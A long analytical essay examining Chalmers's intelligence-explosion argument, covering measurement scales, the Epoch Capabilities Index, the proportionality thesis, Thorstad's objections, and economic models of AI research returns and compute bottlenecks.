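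Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a more direct case. It contains a formal description of its own program and goal, and it rewrites part of itself when its search finds a proof that the change would serve that goal better. The machine is an agent only in the minimal sense that it acts on a goal. The design also suggests an answer to Salib, since a machine that requires such a proof before changing itself runs much less risk of becoming something that works against its goal.

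The proofs are hard to find. A program can sometimes prove that a new sorting method is faster, but it is much harder to prove that a new way of thinking will work better in a world the program doesn't fully understand. In the 2012 symposium, Schmidhuber presented Gödel machines as being well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers advised caution about researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks, and was wary of the large gap between the theory and its implementation.

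## The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Every step in the chain from AI_1 to AI_50 compares two systems by their intelligence. Many people doubt that a single number can capture intelligence, so Chalmers restates the argument in terms of specific abilities, such as programming, that we can compare one at a time.

### Whether there is one thing to measure

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence called g, though Chalmers notes that the statistician Cosma Shalizi regards g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real, it may be specific to human brains, so a measure that predicts many abilities in people might predict very few in machines. For example, someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other mathematics too, but a pocket calculator multiplies them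 faster and can't do much else.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that it is meaningless to call anything smarter than humans. He sees no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than humans at most other things. He expects AI systems to be similar mixtures, better than humans in many ways but never in all, because a design that does everything has to sacrifice some performance at each thing.

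Kelly is right that some pairs of minds have no clear order, but others can be ranked. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it is more intelligent however we weight the tasks. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in this way. If each system in the chain were better than its maker at everything, we could call that progress without an agreed measure, although we would still need one to decide when the chain had reached AI++.

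In the 2012 symposium, Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to capture. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure. He is right about the importance of such an explosion, but the argument also needs a measure on which higher scores bring a greater ability to build AI. A measure of what we care about might include tact and good prose, so it could be a poor guide to that ability.

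### What a change of scale does

Even if everyone agrees on the order of the systems, we can attach numbers to them in many ways, and the choice determines whether the numbers take off. Take the chain in which AI_1 scores 100 and each later system scores 10% more than its maker. Suppose that on some test, each system's odds of solving a problem are its score divided by 100. AI_1 has even odds, so it solves half the problems. AI_50 has odds of about 107 to 1, so it solves 99.1%.

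| System | Open-ended score | Percentage on the test | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI_1 | 100 | 50.0% | 2.00 |
| AI_2 | 110 | 52.4% | 2.04 |
| AI_11 | 259 | 72.2% | 2.41 |
| AI_21 | 673 | 87.1% | 2.83 |
| AI_31 | 1,745 | 94.6% | 3.24 |
| AI_41 | 4,526 | 97.8% | 3.66 |
| AI_50 | 10,672 | 99.1% | 4.03 |

The systems are the same in every column. On the open-ended scale, their lead over us grows without limit. On the percentage scale, their scores level off, and the last of the 49 steps adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. No system can score more than twice as high as AI_1 on that scale, so AI++ would be impossible by definition if it had to score a hundred times as high. On the logarithmic scale, every step adds the same 0.04, and all 49 together only double AI_1's score.

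A sceptic could therefore seem to refute the argument by reporting intelligence in percentages. An enthusiast could exaggerate progress by raising two to the power of each score, which turns the series 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 4, 8, 16. Chalmers therefore accepts only scales that match our intuitive judgements of intelligence. This rule excludes the percentage scale, because a test can have a maximum score even if systems far more intelligent than AI_1 are possible.

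Intuition is much less help in choosing between the open-ended and logarithmic scales. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the footballer Zinedine Zidane as an example. He didn't run ten times as fast as a typical professional or kick the ball ten times as hard, but the best players can earn many times as much as the rest and win many times as many championships. Zidane was slightly better or vastly better, depending on whether we measure skills or results. Our intuitions are likely to be even less reliable about systems far beyond any human.

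### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a single scale for AI models called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. At its launch the index combined nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The formula behind it, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

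expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the available scores. A model gets a high rating for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

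The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. These estimates are fairly rough. Fable 5 beat the previous record by less than one point, but its score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

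Epoch AI warns that a score has no meaning by itself. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and it could have chosen other numbers. We therefore can't use the index to say that one model is 10% more capable than another. A score 10% above Fable 5's is about 16 points higher, or 14 months of progress at the recent rate. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, a 10% increase would be about 6 points, or five months of progress.

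Differences between scores are more meaningful. According to Epoch, a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the even spacing comes from the formula, and that other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well.

Equal gains on the index also aren't equal gains on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every four months. The same progress would then look steady on the index and exponential in hours, as the chain from AI_1 does in the logarithmic and open-ended columns. According to the essay, if capability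 were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

The main problem for the amplification premise is that an ECI point does not correspond to a fixed amount of design capacity. A point represents a change in benchmark scores, and nobody has established how much better a system a model could build if it scored one point higher. The difference might be very small until a model can do research unaided, and large after that. Two models with the same score may also differ in their ability to design AI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models do better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect a sudden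 acceleration caused by automated AI research. Detecting one would provide useful evidence that design capacity had risen, but only after the better models had been built.

To recognise AI+, we also have to compare models with people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts both on one scale but acknowledges that this is questionable, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It also presents a version that measures four separate abilities instead of one.

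### Chalmers's version

In the original argument, intelligence both makes a system better at building AI and is what we care about. Chalmers assigns these two roles to separate capacities, G and H. We can choose G for its usefulness in design and H for its importance to us, which removes the drawback of his answer to Dennett.

He represents each capacity by a positive number, which is higher for systems with more of the capacity. He then defines four terms:

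- **G′** (read "G prime") is the highest G that a system can create. If G is programming ability, and the best artificial programmer we can build scores 110, then G′(us) = 110.
- G **strictly tracks** H if a system with more G than another always has at least proportionately more H. In symbols, if G(a) > G(b), then H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).
- G **loosely tracks** H if a high enough G guarantees any level of H we choose. In symbols, for every y there is an x such that if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y. Systems with that much G must also be possible.
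- G is **self-amplifying** relative to us if G′(us) > G(us) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from us. A system is downstream if it comes from a series that starts with us, in which each member creates the next and G always rises.

The argument has two premises, that G is self-amplifying relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far above human levels. The derivation follows the original one, with G in place of intelligence:

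1. Let AI_0 be us. Since G′(AI_0) > G(AI_0), we can create an AI_1 with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI_1)/G(AI_0), which is greater than 1.
2. G strictly tracks G′, so G′(AI_1) ≥ δ × G′(AI_0).
3. We created AI_1, so G′(AI_0) is at least G(AI_1). Therefore G′(AI_1) ≥ δ × G(AI_1), which means that AI_1 can create an AI_2 with at least δ times its own G.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI_2 and every later system. Absent defeaters, G(AI_n) ≥ δ^n × G(AI_0), which exceeds any number if n is large enough.
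5. G loosely tracks H, so H eventually exceeds any number too.

This argument doesn't use the notion of intelligence, and steps 1 to 4 don't use H either. The argument still needs the proportionality thesis, now stated as the requirement that G strictly track G′.

The problem of choosing a scale also remains, because strict tracking compares ratios. Suppose we score 100 for programming, AI_1 scores 110 and the best system AI_1 can build scores 121. From us to AI_1, both G and G′ rise by 10%, so strict tracking holds. If we take logarithms of the scores, G rises by 2.07% and G′ by only 2.03%, so strict tracking fails although no system has changed. Chalmers mentions in passing that we might require the numbers to match degrees of the capacity in some formal or intuitive sense. We clearly need this requirement, but it should be easier to meet for a specific ability than for intelligence. For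 example, if we measure programming by the length of the longest working program a system can write, "twice as long" has a clear meaning.

### Programming and scientific reasoning

Chalmers suggests programming ability as G and some specific reasoning ability as H. If programming ability rises by 10% per generation, it will be 107 times ours after 49 generations. If H is scientific reasoning, the effect on it depends on how closely it is related to programming ability.

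| How scientific reasoning depends on programming | Scientific reasoning after 49 generations | Generations for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| It rises in proportion. | 107 times ours | 49 |
| It rises as the two-thirds power, so 10% more programming ability brings 6.6% more. | 22 times ours | 73 |
| Each tenfold rise in programming adds an amount equal to our present level. | 3 times ours | 2,392 |
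| It keeps rising but never reaches twice our level. | Just under twice ours | Never |

Loose tracking holds in the first three rows, so Chalmers's conclusion follows in each of them. But loose tracking is a very weak condition. If a superhuman AI scientist were still 2,392 generations away, it might never be built in practice, even if AI's programming ability had exploded long before.

In the last row, every improvement in programming still brings some improvement in science, but loose tracking fails because H has a ceiling. Chalmers informally describes loose tracking as the condition that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. This case fits that description, so the derivation needs the formal definition, which excludes it.

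The last row is an example of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, where G explodes and the capacity we care about does not. He suggests that programming ability might improve without similar improvement in the abilities to solve social problems, wage war and make peace. Kelly gives a reason to expect a similar obstacle in science. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature, because the answer depends on many experiments not yet done. This is a good objection if H is the ability to cure diseases quickly, but a weaker one if H is the ability to reason well from the available data. Anyone who uses the argument to predict cures should therefore use the first definition of H and defend the claim that H, so defined, increases with G.

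As in the original argument, Chalmers needs the correlation to hold only within one type of system that can keep building more of its own type. He also allows G and H to amplify each other. For instance, better scientific reasoning might lead to better chips, which might make it easier to build systems that are good at both programming and science.

### Happiness

The argument is much harder to make if H is happiness. We have no particular reason to think that better programmers are happier, so G may not track H at all. Chalmers replies that G need only track H′, the highest level of H that a system can *create*. AI_20 might be no happier than AI_1 and still be able to build a very happy system. That system could be AI_21 or an offshoot that never designs anything.

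The reply works for many abilities, because a maker often doesn't need the ability it builds, as with chess programs. But it doesn't remove upper limits. If there is a greatest possible happiness, no designer can create more than that, so H′ has the same limit as H.

It is also unclear what being a hundred times as happy would mean. Chalmers avoided doubts about machine consciousness by measuring intelligence through behaviour, but he can't do the same with happiness, because a system might behave exactly like a happy one and feel nothing.

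The reply also depends on an extra motive. Each system only has to want to build a better programmer for the chain to continue, but some must also want to make happy systems if the chain is to produce any, as Chalmers acknowledges. So the chain could reach superhuman programming without producing any happy systems, even if every member knew how to make one.

A maker may also need some way to tell whether it has succeeded. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI kept producing major mathematical proofs but remained remarkably bad at writing. Developers have become far better at building AI, so their models should write well by now if the ability to build AI closely tracked the ability to build AI that writes well. One likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof, while nobody has an equally reliable test of good prose. If so, H′ should follow G more closely for mathematics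 and programming than for writing, wisdom or happiness.

### Uneven abilities in current models

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on cognitive tests. This is some evidence that useful correlations between abilities hold among today's language models. But developers build these models by similar methods, so the correlations might not hold if the methods changed, and a long chain of AI systems would probably involve several such changes.

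The correlations are also loose. Mowshowitz, who found GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but low in wisdom, added in *AI #197* that it had become less useful in many ways. If he is right, usefulness does not strictly track intelligence, because it fell while intelligence rose. It could still track intelligence loosely, since loose tracking allows setbacks as long as a large enough gain in intelligence eventually makes up for them.

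Learning from experience may be another weak point. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with repeated attempts at a complex board game, and reported that they seemed to struggle. A system with this weakness could still be an excellent programmer, but it would be seriously handicapped as a scientist, because scientists have to learn from failed experiments.

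To test for correlation obstacles directly, we would need to know whether such abilities rise at the same rate. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which we could take as measures of G and H, but they can't show whether mathematics is keeping pace with software. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both indices to the level of the general index. They can still show that a particular model is better at software than at mathematics, relative to other models.

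## Whether more intelligence brings proportionately better design

The proportionality thesis has to hold for whichever ability the chain amplifies, so that every increase in a system's ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability of the best system it can build. Chalmers suspected that his argument might depend on this thesis.

Even if each system is a slightly better designer than its maker, the gains may keep shrinking and never add up to superintelligence. Defenders of the thesis therefore have to show that increases in intelligence continue to bring proportionate improvements in design.

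### How the thesis could fail

Chalmers considers three "structural obstacles", meaning ways an ability might fail to amplify itself. One is an upper limit on intelligence, which he doubts is anywhere near the human level. In their Forethought report on the automation of AI research, Eth and Davidson add that humans are presumably the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent animals possible. They also expect the first AI systems able to do all AI research to need far more computation in training than a human brain performs as a person grows up, which suggests that better methods could get the same result with less. These are good reasons to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but none of them shows that a hundredfold increase is possible.

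Take-off could also fail. Much higher intelligence may be possible, but humans may be below the point at which a system can create something more intelligent than itself. This is mainly a problem for the extension premise, because the amplification premise assumes that an AI+ already exists. In that case take-off has already happened, unless the AI+ was built by a company that is still a better designer than the AI+ is.

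Chalmers thinks that diminishing returns may be the most serious of these obstacles. In his own example, the gains halve from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and so never total more than about 21%. But halving is a steep decline, and a gentler one leads much further:

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Level the chain approaches, if AI_0 scores 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
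| 95% | 7.0 |
| 98% | 132 |
| 100% | No limit |

A hundredfold increase requires each gain to be about 98% as large as the last. We couldn't distinguish this case from the 95% case by watching the first few generations. If the first gain were 10%, the next two would be 9.8% and 9.6% in the 98% case and 9.5% and 9.0% in the 95% case, and no measure of intelligence comes close to that precision. Early success would therefore be poor evidence about whether the chain ends at seven times AI_0's intelligence or at more than a hundred times.

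### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers thinks systems with 10% more ability are likely to make intellectual breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10%. His evidence is that even among humans, relatively small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person has designed nothing of importance.

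Chalmers also considers whether designers might get stuck. Someone who makes only small changes and keeps the ones that help, a method known as hill-climbing, may reach a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. He thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a design is stuck only if no small change in any of them helps. If, for illustration, a design has 20 independent features and each has an even chance of being beyond improvement, only about one design in a million is stuck. A designer can also notice a promising design that is very different from the current one and build it without building the designs in between.

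This is a good answer to the worry about dead ends, but not to the worry about diminishing returns. We can be sure that some improvement exists without knowing how long it will take to find, and a design with more features has more changes to try. Leaping has a similar difficulty, because someone has to recognise the promising design, and once designers have tried the obvious ones, the rest may be harder to recognise.

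Chalmers's parody of Good's argument, in which a superteacher trains better teachers who train still better ones, is a useful test of the Turing example. Differences in teaching ability also seem to lead to large differences in pupils. Socrates taught Plato and Plato taught Aristotle, while most teachers of the time taught nobody who is remembered today. If Turing's example supports proportionality for design, the example of Socrates and Plato should support it for teaching, yet no teaching explosion followed.

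The obvious difference, which Chalmers mentioned, is that teachers are limited by the pupil's brain. AI designers don't face the same limit, because they can change a system's architecture and give it more hardware. That seems to me the right kind of reply, but it relies on facts about AI design rather than on anything Turing said. It is also weaker if AI systems have to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, because they then also have a capacity they can't enlarge.

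### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants Chalmers for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. But he denies that we have good reason to expect intelligence to keep growing for long enough. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off. A well-known 1960 model projected from past trends that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but in 2026 it is a little over eight billion.

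Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than the amplification premise. As he defines it, the hypothesis predicts that the intelligence of self-improving systems will grow at an *accelerating* rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. But at that rate a hundredfold increase would take just over 13 years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. Someone could agree with Thorstad about the singularity hypothesis and still accept the amplification premise.

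Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AI systems would not remove it.

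His example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up that pace rose eighteenfold. This is strong evidence that ideas got harder to find, but it doesn't show that an improving designer would slow down. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research, and their research effort had doubled with each doubling of transistors, they would have provided far more than the extra effort needed.

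Thorstad can reply that chips are not researchers and that more transistors don't mean proportionately more intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

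The claim about hardware and intelligence is plausible, but whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale. The survey uses Elo ratings for chess and Go, and linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and METR's time horizon is now a candidate. But he is right to insist that his opponents also show that higher scores on the measure bring proportionately greater ability to design AI.

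Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine hours of a ten-hour task shrink to nothing, the task still takes an hour, so it is only ten times as fast. Hardware production has many such slow parts, including mining materials, building factories and generating power. Physics imposes further limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and denser circuits need so much energy that they risk overheating. He thinks these limits will slow growth while designers look for ways around them, and perhaps afterwards too, but he doesn't claim that they make a singularity impossible.

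His criticism of the Turing example damages Chalmers's argument more than anything else in the paper. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it is weak evidence of what happens after dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

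Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking about design ability throughout. Thorstad answers that the example would then fail, because Turing's achievement is evidence that his design ability was far above average rather than slightly above it, and the machines he designed may have had none. This seems decisive against the example, since a chain needs designers who produce better designers, and Turing produced a machine that could not design anything. The thesis could still be true, but Chalmers offers little other evidence for it.

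### Weaker versions of the hypothesis

*Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote in reply to critics such as Thorstad, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Both concern a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but the weak version makes more modest claims about growth. The paper argues that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It then uses a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning to argue that the strong version is also plausible.

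*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* agrees with critics that the most extreme take-off scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI models' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

These positions are sensible on safety, since a system need not be a hundred times as intelligent as a human to be dangerous. They give less support to Chalmers's argument. If AI systems tripled in intelligence within a year and then levelled off, the weak version might well be true, but the amplification premise would still be false. The premise also differs from the strong version, because it requires an enormous total increase in intelligence but not an accelerating one. Evidence that progress will be fast for a year or two is therefore only weak evidence that it will reach AI++.

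### A model of research returns

Bostrom had already expressed the dispute as a fraction in *Superintelligence*, where the rate at which intelligence improves is design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. He gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this by supposing that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort behind hardware rose eighteenfold and that capacity is not intelligence. Both objections are right, but an explosion can happen even if recalcitrance rises, provided that effort rises faster.

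Economists' models of research make this precise. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the research effort that goes into improving them. Then, with a suitable unit of time:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress extra effort brings. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If λ is lower, it brings less than twice the progress because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of capability makes further progress twice as hard.

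While people do the research, R and A can grow at different rates. If AI systems take over all of it and their research effort equals their capability, then R = A and the growth rate is A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

If λ = 1 and β = ½, and the first doubling of capability takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six months. The times shrink so quickly that, in the equation, capability becomes infinite after about three years and five months. If λ = 1 and β = 2, the growth rate is 1/A, so capability rises by the same amount every year, and the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad could be right about the fishing pond even if progress speeds up.

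The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, progress accelerates if and only if r is above 1. The table shows what different values of r imply if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for a hundredfold increase |
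|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 99 years |

If every designer works for the same amount of time, an r of exactly 1 gives the same percentage gain in each generation, as the proportionality thesis requires. If r is below 1, the thesis fails, but an r of 0.7 still produces a hundredfold increase in 18 years. The threshold of 1 therefore matters much more for whether there is an explosion than for whether there is AI++.

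Chalmers's gains, which halve at each step, also shrink far faster than anything in the table implies. With an r of 0.5, successive gains over equal periods might be 10%, 9.1% and 8.3%, and their total has no limit. No constant r above zero produces a ceiling, so r would have to fall towards zero as systems improve. Forethought expects this to happen eventually, as software approaches the best that a given amount of hardware can support, but nobody knows how far away that is.

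The main difficulty with applying the model to Chalmers's argument is that A can rise without any single system becoming more intelligent. Eth and Davidson count a software improvement as a doubling of A if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. An improvement that lets the same chips run twice as many copies therefore counts, and A could rise a hundredfold through such improvements alone. By Chalmers's definitions, that would be a population explosion.

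*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately. It lets each unit of computing power do more research, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so doing some of them extremely well can't make up for neglecting the rest. If a tenth of the tasks require humans, a million more copies of today's system will be little help with those tasks, but a more capable system might be able to take them over.

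Setting R equal to A is a large assumption too. A critic can object that a thousand copies of one system will have similar ideas and so contribute less than a thousand different researchers. A defender can answer that a company hiring a thousand more people has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, while every copy of its best researcher is as good as the original. The defender is probably right about the first few copies and the critic about the last few. If each extra copy adds less than the one before, R grows more slowly than A, and r has to be higher than 1 for progress to accelerate.

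Ord criticises models of this kind for failing to distinguish two very different kinds of explosive growth. The equation lets each improvement speed up research immediately, but developers have to finish a new system before it can help build the next. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the time each generation takes. This makes infinite growth in a finite time less likely, but it only slightly weakens the amplification premise. If each generation took a month and brought a gain of 10%, 49 steps would take about four years.

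### Estimates of the ratio

We can estimate r before AI systems do all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, many of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
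| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computer hardware | about 7 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the software results from Epoch AI. Its range of uncertainty runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this result doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, most of whom weren't trying to improve those algorithms. They also warn that the hardware figures may be too high.

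Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate for software, because most of the studies measure how much computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, which leaves out new abilities. The studies also omit techniques applied after the main training, such as better prompts and tools. Eth and Davidson think each omission might double r, and their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

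These adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their size is little more than a guess. Including new abilities is particularly important for Chalmers's argument, because a more efficient version of an existing system doesn't count as more intelligent. But nobody has measured progress in new abilities well. The estimates based on good data mostly concern efficiency, and the case for an r well above 1 depends partly on the abilities they omit.

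All the estimates also describe people improving systems below the level of AI+. If r falls as software improves, we can infer little about AI_30 from a value of 1.4 today.

### Whether computing power caps the ratio

The estimates come from decades in which researchers had more and more computing power. Faster chips let them run more experiments and invent new algorithms suited to each larger scale. Both advantages would disappear if AI systems had to improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips, so Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for that case to between 0.5 and 2. In the table of doubling times, a hundredfold increase takes 99 years at 0.5 and three years at 2.

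*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds other inputs to the equation. Research effort becomes C^γ × P^(1−γ), where C is thinking, P is everything else and γ (gamma) is the weight on thinking. Labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, which suggests a γ of 0.7. If AI multiplies C while P stays fixed, r has to exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for progress to accelerate. The estimate for image recognition would be just below that threshold. The true weight on thinking could be higher, though, because AI might do some of the work that the other 30% now pays for.

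This formula still allows more thinking to compensate for any shortage of computing power, however severe. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether this is true. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A company short of chips can make do with more researchers if σ is high, but if σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

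Their baseline model suggested that researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so an explosion could proceed without more chips. A second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, put σ at about zero. Neither result is firm because the data were limited, particularly on wages and companies' research computing power.

The two models differ over what counts as a useful experiment. Suppose that better software cuts the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to a tenth. A company can then run ten times as many experiments of the old size on the same chips. But suppose it must test ideas on models as large as its best one, and its new best model would have needed ten times as much computing power with the old software. Each test then uses as much computing power as before, so the company can run no more of them. Better software therefore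 relieves the shortage of computing power only if small experiments remain informative.

Eth and Davidson think small experiments will often be a good guide to how larger systems behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from earlier models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computation. The GPT-4 case is encouraging, but OpenAI was predicting how a familiar kind of model would behave at a larger size. Small experiments may be a worse guide to entirely new designs, and a long chain of AI systems would probably need such designs.

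Training time is a similar problem because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If training became thirty times as efficient, developers could use a factor of three of that gain to cut a two-month run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system.

Newer work has not settled the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the feedback from better AI to faster progress could be weakened by a shortage of human labour, of data, or of computing power for experiments, for training or for running AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the possibility that computing power for training or experiments becomes the bottleneck, so its results apply only if it doesn't.

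The pessimistic answer does less damage to the amplification premise than to the case for an explosion. Suppose σ is zero and research effort can grow only as fast as computing power. In the simple model, capability eventually doubles r times for every doubling of computing power. If r is 1.4 and computing power doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase in capability takes about nine and a half years and 27 times as many chips of today's quality. If r is 0.5, it takes about 27 years and 10,000 times as many. Both are within decades, but the second would require much better chips or an enormous expansion of chip production and electricity supply. In that case, Thorstad's physical limits would matter more than the difficulty of finding ideas.

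## Evidence on whether AI systems can build better AI systems

The estimates of r describe how quickly people have improved AI systems, whereas claim (c) is that a significantly more intelligent AI system can build something significantly more intelligent than its predecessor could. The obvious test is to give successive models the same design task and resources, then compare what they build. Nobody seems to have done this in full. Several experiments come close to doing part of it, and AI companies have also published weaker evidence about how much of their research AI now does.

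### A direct test

Suppose researchers took four successive models from one developer and gave each a month, the same chips and the same training data to produce the best new model it could without human help. They would then score makers and products on one scale. Ratios on that scale would have to mean something, as they do for the length of the longest working program a system can write. Two invented sets of results show what the researchers would be looking for:

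| Maker's score | Product's score if the proportionality thesis holds | Product's score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 110 | 44 | 42 |
| 121 | 48 | 43 |
| 133 | 53 | 43.6 |

Better makers build better products in both cases, but in the right-hand column the percentage gain halves each time. So evidence that newer models are better designers isn't enough to establish the amplification premise.

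All the products in the table are much weaker than their makers, because nobody is likely to give each model a leading developer's budget. This doesn't affect claim (c), which is only about how the products compare with one another. But the chain also requires each system to surpass its maker, and a low-budget test can't show whether any of them could.

Giving every model "the same resources" is hard because developers usually train newer models on newer papers. A newer model might therefore build better systems only because its training data includes more of what people have discovered. Giving every model the same library would reduce this problem. Each model would also need several attempts, since claim (c) concerns the best system a maker can create. A useful control would have the oldest model do all the designing for several rounds, starting each time from its previous product. Progress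 in the control would come from accumulated work, so any extra progress when newer models do the designing would be due to better designers.

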